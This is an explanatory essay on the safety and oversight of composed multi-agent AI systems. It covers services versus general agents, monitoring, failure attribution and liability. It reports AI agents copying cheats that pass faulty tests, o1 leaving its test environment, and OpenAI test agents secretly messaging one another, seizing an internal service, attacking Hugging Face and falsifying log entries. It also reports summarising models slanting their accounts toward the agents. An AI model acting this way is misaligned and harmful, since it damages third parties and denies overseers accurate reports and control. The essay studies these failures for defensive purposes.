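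Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. A likely reason is that even the rejected cheats showed them how to pass the faulty test.

The effect could also carry over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

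#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from a single source. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, that share reached only 12%.

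Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents. This is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, so something else, such as repeated failures by honest neighbours, may also have encouraged agents to cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so even a planted cheat doesn't always spread.

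Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread among agents that rarely cheat when working alone, but not how often it starts or spreads in systems that companies use.

### Which failures do better handoffs fix?

Better handoffs help when one component has the right information but the next receives it incomplete, late or in the wrong form. Format errors are the easiest to fix, because software can reject a malformed message and request another. In Tempe, the handoff from the classifier to the path predictor would have been better if the system had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. In the invoice system, clearer text from the document reader would have saved computation.

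Labels in a handoff can also mislead the agents that receive them. In Vaid's teams, "accepted" meant only that code had passed the visible tests, but in their written reasoning, agents often cited the label as a reason to copy a cheat. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it also passes hidden tests.

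The effect of a warning also depends on when and where it appears. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if software had already labelled it "accepted". In another experiment, an honest agent left a note above its own code in the shared record, but this made almost no difference.

As Cemri and colleagues argue, however, standard message formats won't fix misalignment between agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from forecasting. In one, the later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. A cleaner message format would have fixed neither problem, because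 the first system needed a check on the evidence and the second needed a way to preserve disagreement.

When the danger comes from combining agents' abilities, making it easier for them to share information can increase it. If one agent can read private records and another can email outsiders, they are safe only while records can't pass between them. An engineer who helps them share information, perhaps so they can answer customers faster, could remove that protection without changing either agent.

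## Would many bounded services be safer than one general agent?

Many bounded services would probably be safer than one general agent with lasting goals, if the services stay within their bounds and someone controls how they fit together. It is less clear whether developers would keep using bounded services if general agents did the job better or more cheaply. Critics raised this doubt in 2019, before general models could do much useful work as agents.

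### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued against a picture of advanced AI in which one system learns to improve itself, overtakes people at everything, and pursues its own goals in the world. Researchers call such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. It could be dangerous with almost any open-ended goal, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help it reach that goal.

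Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI does not have to take this form. His argument has five steps:

1. AI comes from research and development, which consists of many separate jobs, such as devising training methods, writing tests and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
2. If AI can take over human tasks, it can take over these jobs one by one. AI would then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.
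3. People value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft. A service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time.
4. Services can call on other services, and making a new service is itself a service. A collection that includes this one can grow to cover any task.
5. Such a collection could do whatever an AGI agent could do, though no part of it would need a goal that outlasts its current task.

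Drexler calls a collection of many bounded services "comprehensive AI services". His favourite example is an AI translator, which might improve by learning psychology, history and chemistry but would still take in a text, return a translation and stop. On this view, great knowledge doesn't by itself give a system a reason to seek power.

He also separates learning from doing. People keep learning as they work, but developers can release a fixed version of a model, collect data from all its copies and train the next version elsewhere. A fixed version is easier to test than a system that changes during use.

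One theoretical objection was that a group of highly rational services would behave like a single agent anyway. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. But a group's choices can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C, which they rank from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no utility function fits the group's choices. A group without a consistent goal can still do harm, though, and Drexler accepts that organisations using bounded services may themselves seek power and resources.

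### The safety benefits, and their limits

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research can be divided into separate tasks. Some services could model cells or run experiments, while others could compare proposals for funding. Kidnapping people would not help a service whose only task is to model tumours. People would oversee treatment and experiments on living subjects, as the law already requires.

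Dividing the work also gives developers more control. They can decide what information each service receives, whether it remembers earlier jobs and how much computation it may use. They can also test each service separately before adding it to a system. If the same ability were part of an agent with its own goals, a good test result would be harder to trust, because the agent might have a reason to deceive the testers.

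Drexler also wants services to check one another. Some would propose plans, others would look for flaws, and others would predict whether people would approve. Because different models make many of the same errors, these checks would probably catch fewer problems than the same number of independent checkers would.

Drexler accepted that services could help criminals, make products more addictive, or interact in ways that resemble an agent with goals. They would also make an AGI agent easier to build, and he expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that defenders would by then have very capable security services.

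In the discussion below Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked why defenders would get that head start. Somebody could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and give both access to the internet, and the result would be close to an AGI agent. Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people could at least read the plan before the second service acted on it. That is an advantage over an agent whose plans are hidden, but a developer in a hurry could skip that step. A planning service can also stay within its bounded task and still produce a plan that is dangerous to carry out.

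### Could services compete with a unified agent?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that a very capable system of services would be much less likely than a unified agent to cause a catastrophe. But he doubted that developers could have both safety and performance, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

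One reason is that some tasks don't divide well. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. If one service did the understanding and another did the writing, the first would have to pass that whole impression to the second. Ngo accepts that an advanced system might have modules, but he expects the best modules to emerge from training and to do work that people can't easily describe. He points out that if those modules counted as services, so would the lobes of the human brain, and calling something a service would no longer imply any safety.

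Drexler answered a similar objection in emails to Shah, who published parts of them. He attributed the belief that unified agents are naturally more flexible or efficient to "an illusion of simplicity" created by hiding the machinery in a closed box. He argued that a unified agent would still need to contain the equivalent of every service and a way to coordinate them. This is a fair point about complexity, but it doesn't show that people can divide up the work as well as training can.

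Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power. He expected integrated systems to replace them later, one task at a time. He also separated two questions that the debate had often treated as one: whether systems will be modular and easy to inspect, and whether an integrated system will have long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler about the first, but thought it reasonable to expect that even integrated systems would stay specialised for bounded tasks.

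The examples of drone racing and driving support Shah on both questions. Engineers have merged some of the separate modules, which makes the systems harder to inspect, but a merged racing network still only flies a drone. General language models are a harder case because the same model can attempt almost any task.

#### The service that manages the others

A person or a system has to choose which services to use. Ngo argues that a service able to combine others for any new task would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow complex, long-term plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide this managing service into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether a divided system could compete.

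Current orchestrators, such as Nvidia's Orchestrator-8B, are a limited version of this manager. Each run covers a single task, which is some evidence that a manager can have a bounded job. An orchestrator that ran a company's operations for a year would be much closer to what worried Ngo.

### Do tools turn into agents?

In this debate, a tool gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

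The first is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, keeping that person involved means the system can never become more than twice as fast. If people take up a fraction h of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ h. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human judgement added a lot at first. By around 2007, according to Gwern, mistakes by the human partners increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

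The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, and it can use the result of one attempt to decide what to try next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it needed to play against itself to become better than any of them. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

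Much of this is compatible with Drexler's proposal, because his services can include agents as long as their tasks are bounded. AlphaGo's self-play, for example, took place during development, and the finished program only had to choose moves in a game. Both writers discuss software that searches for better neural network designs, which Gwern uses to show the value of acting and Drexler treats as a case of research being automated one task at a time. The economic argument is more of a problem for Drexler, because it implies that developers have a reason to keep extending an agent's task and removing the points where a person could intervene.

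*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar argument about current models. It says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them, and that models tend to act more like agents as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The task was bounded, but o1 still went beyond what its testers had in mind.

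#### Competition and human decisions

Drexler answers the economic argument by distinguishing tactics from strategy. He accepts that competition will push people to give AI control of fast decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. Leaders would therefore lose little by keeping the final choice, and he expects them to want to keep it.

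Ngo doubts that this would last. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep them. The separate services could then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

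Drexler also argued that oversight need not slow AI research. People could guide and monitor it from outside the fastest part of the process, and pay closer attention when developers turned the results into products. Participants in a workshop on automated AI research were less optimistic, according to *Into the mist* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI. They forecast that human oversight would probably decline as AI did more of the work, and that faster progress would make problems harder to notice and correct. Drexler's distinction doesn't rule out this gradual loss of control, because many small decisions can shape a strategy before anyone presents it to a leader.

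### What the forecast got right

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after four years of rapid progress in language models. He thought its general picture had held up well, although the technology was unlike anything he had expected. People were using AI mainly through services, and AI was helping to develop AI, for example by producing training data, without any model rewriting itself. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with predicting before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of interacting services.

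Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide those services, but one language model can provide many of them. He acknowledged that this weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complex to build, though he did not think it settled the matter. He also thought general agents had become easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them. Ngo had predicted part of this in 2019, when he argued that if many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system.

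This weakens the safety argument, because a general model told only to translate still has abilities that a model trained only to translate would lack. Drexler accepted that language models could easily play the part of a dangerous agent if someone prompted them to.

In later work, Drexler applies the idea of bounded services to general models. *Role Architectures* proposes giving a language model a specific role, a task with a clear end, and a fixed set of inputs and permitted actions. Developers would then only have to make the model behave acceptably in that role, which is much easier than making it behave well in every situation. In what he calls an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise them to help people choose, and others carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan. By June 2025, in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, he was describing even the generalist as having "a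 specialized role" among other AI systems.

Most of today's agents fall between Drexler's services and the AGI agent he argued against. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a trained model connected to ordinary software through text or other symbols. The software runs the loop and can store the goal, the plan and the record of earlier steps outside the model. Developers can therefore inspect or change what is stored, or stop the loop, which they could not easily do if everything were inside one network. The paper notes that the same arrangement can create bottlenecks and make a system overly sensitive to what passes between the model and the software. This may give developers who want better performance a reason to move more control into the model.

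### General ability spread across a network

A collection of services could also become generally capable without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that this level of ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

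Their example is producing a financial report. One agent divides the work, a second finds company filings and news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. A larger network could work the same way with many more skills, and its agents could find or buy the skills they lacked from one another. The agents might even hire people for narrow jobs, such as manual work, while setting the goals themselves.

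Tomašev and colleagues give mainly economic reasons to expect this. The best general model is too expensive for many tasks, which creates demand for cheaper specialists, and shared protocols make it easier to connect them. The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at using agents already in the network.

The evidence on whether a network would reach AGI before a single model is mixed, since teams of agents beat single agents mainly on work that can be divided up and done in parallel. General models have also improved greatly since the paper appeared, which weakens its point that no single model has the full range of human skills. The hypothesis is more plausible where agents have something that one model can't simply learn, such as a company's private data, a laboratory or permission to make payments. If some of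 the agents in a network were already AGIs, people would still need ways to govern how they interacted.

#### How would anyone recognise it?

Developers can test a single model before they release it. A network may have no release date and no owner who can test the whole of it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. They propose monitoring three things:

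- the difficulty of the tasks that the most capable groups of agents can complete
- how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability
- whether some agents form a stable group that exchanges large amounts of information, which the researchers call an "intelligence core"

The first part of the test is easy to pass, since even a speech chain does something none of its components can. Breadth is harder to judge. Observers would also need to know how well each agent performs alone and track which agents their operators copy, delete or replace. Because the change may have no clear starting point, Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching how fast a network's abilities grow as well as setting a threshold.

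### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should deal with one another inside a controlled market, with four layers of protection.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules and prices for dealings between agents | Controlled connections to the outside world, verified owners, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm |
| Safety of each agent | Set a minimum standard for joining and staying | Resistance to malicious prompts, a reliable way to stop the agent and any work it has passed to others |
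| Monitoring | Find dangers that the rules did not anticipate | Live tracking of messages and computing power, trained human overseers, simulated attacks on groups of agents |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance priced by risk, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

In the first and most distinctive layer, agents would pay for the harm they cause others, much as a factory pays a pollution tax on its smoke. For example, an agent might fill a shared database with text that is 95% the same as existing entries, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone. The market would charge that agent a high fee, while an agent that added new, verifiable information would pay little.

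Other rules would limit how abilities combine, because two agents that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to call one that reads private data. If activity suddenly surged, automatic circuit breakers could slow some of the agents or pause the whole market, as stock exchanges do in a crash.

The researchers want some of the triggers kept secret because agents might learn to stay just below a known limit. They also want a stop command to reach every task an agent has delegated, which requires a reliable record of who is working for whom.

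Each layer has weaknesses, and Tomašev and colleagues discuss several. A market cut off from the world would be safe but nearly useless, and every connection that makes it useful can also let harm out. Human approval of important actions could fail if agents produced more requests than people could read, or manipulated the people reading them. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers would pay extra for a safety certificate. Whoever controlled the market's central systems, whether a company, a government or the agents themselves, could switch off the protections.

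The layers make up for one another's failures only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the agents, the AI judges that assess their work and the monitoring software all relied on similar models, one weakness could affect three of the layers. The paper reports no experiments with such a market and describes many of the measures as still to be developed. A more basic problem is that the market's rules bind only the agents inside it. Companies can already connect agents over the open internet, so they would need a strong commercial or legal reason to join.

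### Planned and unplanned combinations

The safety benefits Drexler describes mostly depend on having a designer who decides what each service may know, chooses independent critics and tests the whole system. The builders of a speech chain can do all of this. It becomes harder when an orchestrator chooses or creates its workers during the job, but one developer still sets the limits and can stop the system.

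An unplanned combination has no such person. Suppose a retailer's agent finds a supplier's agent through its published card, and the supplier's agent buys a demand forecast from an agent at a third company. Each company may have tested its own agent, but nobody has tested the chain, and the retailer may not know that the third agent exists. If the forecast is wrong, or contains a malicious instruction, the retailer has no direct way to find the source.

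Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on unplanned combinations because the developers of a planned system at least have the opportunity to build in safeguards. Their market would provide some of these safeguards for an unplanned network. Its operators could identify the agents, record what they exchange and stop them, but could not test every combination in advance.

Records of messages would not reveal every kind of coordination either. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. Each algorithm can stay within a narrow task, and there is no message for a gateway to block. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest analysing transactions across the whole market for signs of collusion, such as similar prices from agents that are supposed to be independent.

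## Can people oversee a composed system?

People can oversee a composed system fairly well when it has a few components, fixed handoffs and results that someone can check. Oversight becomes much harder as the number of messages grows. In 2026, OpenAI's staff received several warnings about a large group of agents without realising what the group was doing.

Suppose a company uses a composed system to pay its suppliers. One component reads invoices, another matches them to orders, and a third makes the payments. A manager can read the amounts passed between components, test the invoice reader on old invoices, and give only the payment component access to the bank account. The company can also hold large payments until a person approves them. If one model did the whole job, a person could still approve the payments but would have fewer places to check for mistakes.

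These opportunities help only if people have the right information. If the first component misreads £12,000 as £72,000, the proposed payment may look normal. The person approving it can catch the mistake only by looking at the invoice.

### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in a 2022 essay for the research non-profit Ought that people should supervise how an AI system reaches its results instead of only scoring the results. Ought defines a process-based system as one that splits a task in a way people can understand, with people supervising the individual reasoning steps. Developers train an outcome-based system as a whole, using feedback on its final results.

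One of their examples is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias. It would then combine the studies that passed. A person can check whether a study was a randomised trial without knowing whether iron supplements work.

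Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons for working this way. First, for some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over several decades, nobody can wait for the outcome. Second, a system trained on outcomes may learn to produce results that score well without being good.

They also acknowledge a strong pressure to train all the components together, because this almost always improves the score on any one measure. But training them together can change what the components do, so a component's name can be a poor guide to its function. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games, has one network that represents the position, another that predicts the effect of a move, and a third that evaluates the result. Because DeepMind trained them together to choose winning moves, the second network doesn't have to describe the game in a way that a person could follow.

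A reader of Ought's essay objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to use it to specify the outcome they want. That seems right for a task like paying invoices, where an auditor can check the result later, but it doesn't help with a forecast for 2060, which no one can check for decades.

There is some evidence that supervising steps can also improve results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model for scoring solutions was much more reliable when its training included feedback on each step. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold in other fields, where it is often harder to tell whether a step is right. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that the idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer considers a step's long-term effects when deciding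 whether to approve it, but the system learns only from the approval.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Process supervision assumes that people who check small steps will notice when the whole is wrong. Ought (2020) tested this assumption using people instead of AI systems. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims, each supported by short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it.

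The judges had not read the review. Each saw a single step, such as one of the smaller claims with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four judges rated every step, and one weak step was enough to reject the whole argument.

The experiment covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. When judges saw a claim without any evidence, they did no better than chance. When they saw the steps, the best rule for combining their ratings accepted 11 claims, and ten of those were true. But it rejected 14 true claims, so it was right 69% of the time. Ought chose that rule after seeing the ratings, and two other rules were right only 59% and 55% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

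Many of the mistakes happened because the judges could not see all the evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Only the full review made clear that they were adults. Nine false claims passed under one of the rules, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. Cutting a task into small steps makes each step easier to check, but it can also remove the context that would reveal a mistake.

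Ought later used the method to improve systems built on language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes how a developer runs a system on questions with known answers, finds the step that failed, improves it or splits it into smaller steps, and repeats. The process works only if someone can find the failed step.

### Finding the component that failed

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 records of failed runs from 127 systems of agents. Software had designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their records had at most ten steps. People had designed the other, Magentic-One, whose records had up to 130 steps.

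A run can contain several mistakes, and the system may recover from some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each record and the agent responsible. They spent 84 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per record, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When an agent had searched the web, the experts sometimes had to visit the same pages to check whether it had missed something.

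GPT-4o then labeled the records. Measured against the experts' labels, its best average accuracy was 53.5% for the agent, when it read the whole record at once, and 14.2% for the step, when it judged one step at a time. On the longest records, its accuracy for the step fell almost to zero.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on part of the same collection. The table shows their results below those for GPT-4o when it did not have the right answer to the original question.

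| Model | Agent, short records | Step, short records | Agent, long records | Step, long records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole record at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

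The newer models did far better, but even the best one picked the wrong step in most of the long records. The percentages for the long records seem to come from a sample of only 28 records, so the differences between the newer models could be due to chance.

Imperfect tracing can still help an engineer decide what to improve first. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried with GPT-4o were often wrong about individual runs, but across all of Magentic-One's failures, each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors.

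#### Five films or six?

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from Who&When in which the system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings.

1. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table. In the domestic ranking, *Demon Slayer* was tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* was just below it.
2. At step 16, an agent called Assistant compared the rankings. It left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* as part of the domestic top ten.
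3. At step 19, the system gave its answer, which was five films. The right answer was six.

The wrong number appeared at step 19, but a person can't tell from the number alone where it came from. WebSurfer's table was correct, though someone might suspect WebSurfer because it supplied the facts. To find the mistake, a person has to compare the table with how Assistant used it.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, works out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With the open model GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of all the Who&When records and the exact step in 52.7%. When GLM-5.2 read each record as a whole without DeFA, it found the step in only 17.9%. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also separates the step where an error begins from the steps that pass it on or make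 it visible. Where possible, its method starts from a user's complaint, which is often the first sign that something has gone wrong.

#### How far to trust the scores

DeFA did much better on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, finding the exact step in 80.3% of them. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers created each of its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run. This makes the cause much more certain, but an inserted error can leave clues that a natural one would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs from one of the agent systems, no written reasoning followed the inserted error. In those runs, always choosing the last step with written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time and required no understanding of the task.

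A more basic limit is that someone reading a record can't tell whether a step caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out. Finding out requires correcting the step and running the rest again.

This is easy in a fixed pipeline. If a speech recogniser has turned "can't" into "can", an engineer can correct the transcript and rerun the translator and the synthesiser. It is harder with agents that have changed files, sent messages or read web pages that have since changed, because the engineer has to restore all of that first. The same paper found few methods that restore an agent's state partway through a run and let the same agent continue.

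### When components stop writing to one another

All this tracing depends on records that people or models can read. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each token before it chooses a word, and when two models communicate in text, the second receives only the words. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents reason in these internal numbers and pass them on directly. It needs no extra training, and it was more accurate than strong single models and teams that communicated in text. It also used fewer tokens and ran faster.

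The gain in accuracy makes sense, because a written message can leave out something the next agent needs. But a person reading such a system's log would find long lists of numbers instead of sentences. Developers could also ask each agent to write a summary, but they would need a way to check that the summary matched what the agent had passed on.

Internal numbers are partly readable. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the decisive error in a record from a model's internal activity as it processed that record. With Qwen 7B, a small model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. However, such a classifier detects only what people have labelled in its training examples, whereas someone reading text can notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

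Copies of one model can share internal states most easily, because they represent information in the same way. A separately trained speech recogniser and translator would need a converter to do this, so text is simpler. In this respect, a system of separate specialists is easier to oversee than a team of copies, as long as its developers don't later train the parts together.

### Judging only the result

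The people responsible for a system often see only its final output. This may be enough if they can check the output independently, as with a computer-checked proof. It is not enough for the film count, because people who need the system for this don't already know the right answer.

Not knowing the answer also makes failures harder to trace. Judging one step at a time, GPT-4o found the decisive error in 26% of the short Who&When records when it had the right answer to the original question, and in 15% when it didn't. Developers testing a system usually have the right answers, so tracing may work better for them than for people using the system later.

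Summaries are a partial solution, but their reliability depends on who writes them. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter described an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents and reads only summaries of summaries of their work. The models writing these summaries may leave out the most important information if they are biased in the agents' favor. The commenter also pointed out that agents could coordinate without this being obvious from any single agent's record.

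### What happened with 1,200 agents

The discussion was about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another. By mistake, some of their tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' actions for the independent evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

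These were general agents, about 95% of them copies of one internal research model and the rest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had designed them to work as a system, but they divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. The incident is therefore evidence about overseeing large groups of general agents. It provides little evidence about systems of narrow models such as speech recognisers, which can't look for one another.

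#### What the staff noticed

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. But its staff had already seen several signs of trouble. OpenAI's own report gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission.
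- **27 June:** An alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an internal service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and made some fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **8 to 13 July:** Agents set up a new message board, and some of them went on to attack Hugging Face.
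- **16 and 17 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 and 20 July:** Another alert led to an investigation, and staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents might be responsible.

The alerts worked and the messages were in text, but information was still lost between the people overseeing the agents, as it can be between components. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Staff treated the failed service as a security problem to fix and did not recognise the communication between agents as a problem in itself.

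OpenAI later ran the automated reviewer it uses in its products on some of the agents' records. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, which suggests closer monitoring could have caught the attack earlier. But OpenAI already knew these agents had taken part, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary use.

#### What the investigators could read

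The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. Besides the messages and files, they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each record had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

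They therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless, but the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

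Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they found no specific case of it. They also concluded that they could not have completed the investigation in the time available without AI. Using another company's model might have reduced the risk of a model favoring a copy of itself, but it would not have removed the errors that models from different companies share.

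The records were also missing a small share of the agents' activity, and about 7% of them contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them apparently small experiments. A log is much better evidence if the agents it describes can't change it.

Several people in the online discussion criticised the terms of the investigation. OpenAI had limited it to a short period and seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

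People could discover the problem without reading everything. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, so a single message between them, whatever its content, was enough to show that the isolation had failed.

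## Who is responsible for a composed system, and do current rules cover it?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that assembles a composed system for a high-risk use and sells it under its own name will be responsible for the whole system, even if it made none of the models. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Laws aimed at the most powerful AI apply mainly to single models above a certain size, so they may not cover a combination of smaller models.

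### A blank on a form

Suppose a hospital in the EU uses a composed system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The firm that sells it, the assembler, built it from three other firms' models. A speech recogniser turns the patient's account into text, a general language model uses the text to fill in a form, and a narrow model turns the form into an urgency score for a nurse.

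At first, the language model writes "not asked" when a patient hasn't mentioned a symptom, and the scoring model prompts the nurse to ask about it. After its supplier updates it, the language model leaves those fields blank, which the scoring model treats as "no". A man with mild chest pain doesn't mention that he is short of breath, so he gets a low score, waits three hours and suffers lasting heart damage.

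The language model's supplier can argue that a blank is a normal way to record missing information. The scoring model's supplier can argue that its instructions require an entry in every field. The assembler tested the system before the update, and the nurse followed a score that had been reliable for months. As in the Uber crash, the last person in the chain is the easiest to blame.

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it among government officials in 1980. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which large teams often build partly from other people's code.

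Tracing which component failed is difficult, but even a perfect trace would not settle who was responsible here. It would show that a blank became a "no", but not who was responsible for preventing that, because at least three companies could have done so.

Separate updates make the problem worse because the exact combination of models that harmed the patient may be one that nobody tested. If each of the three suppliers updates its model four times a year, on different dates, the hospital uses 13 versions of the system in that year. The assembler would have to retest the whole system 12 times, and a supplier may not know that the hospital exists.

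### How the AI Act divides the duties

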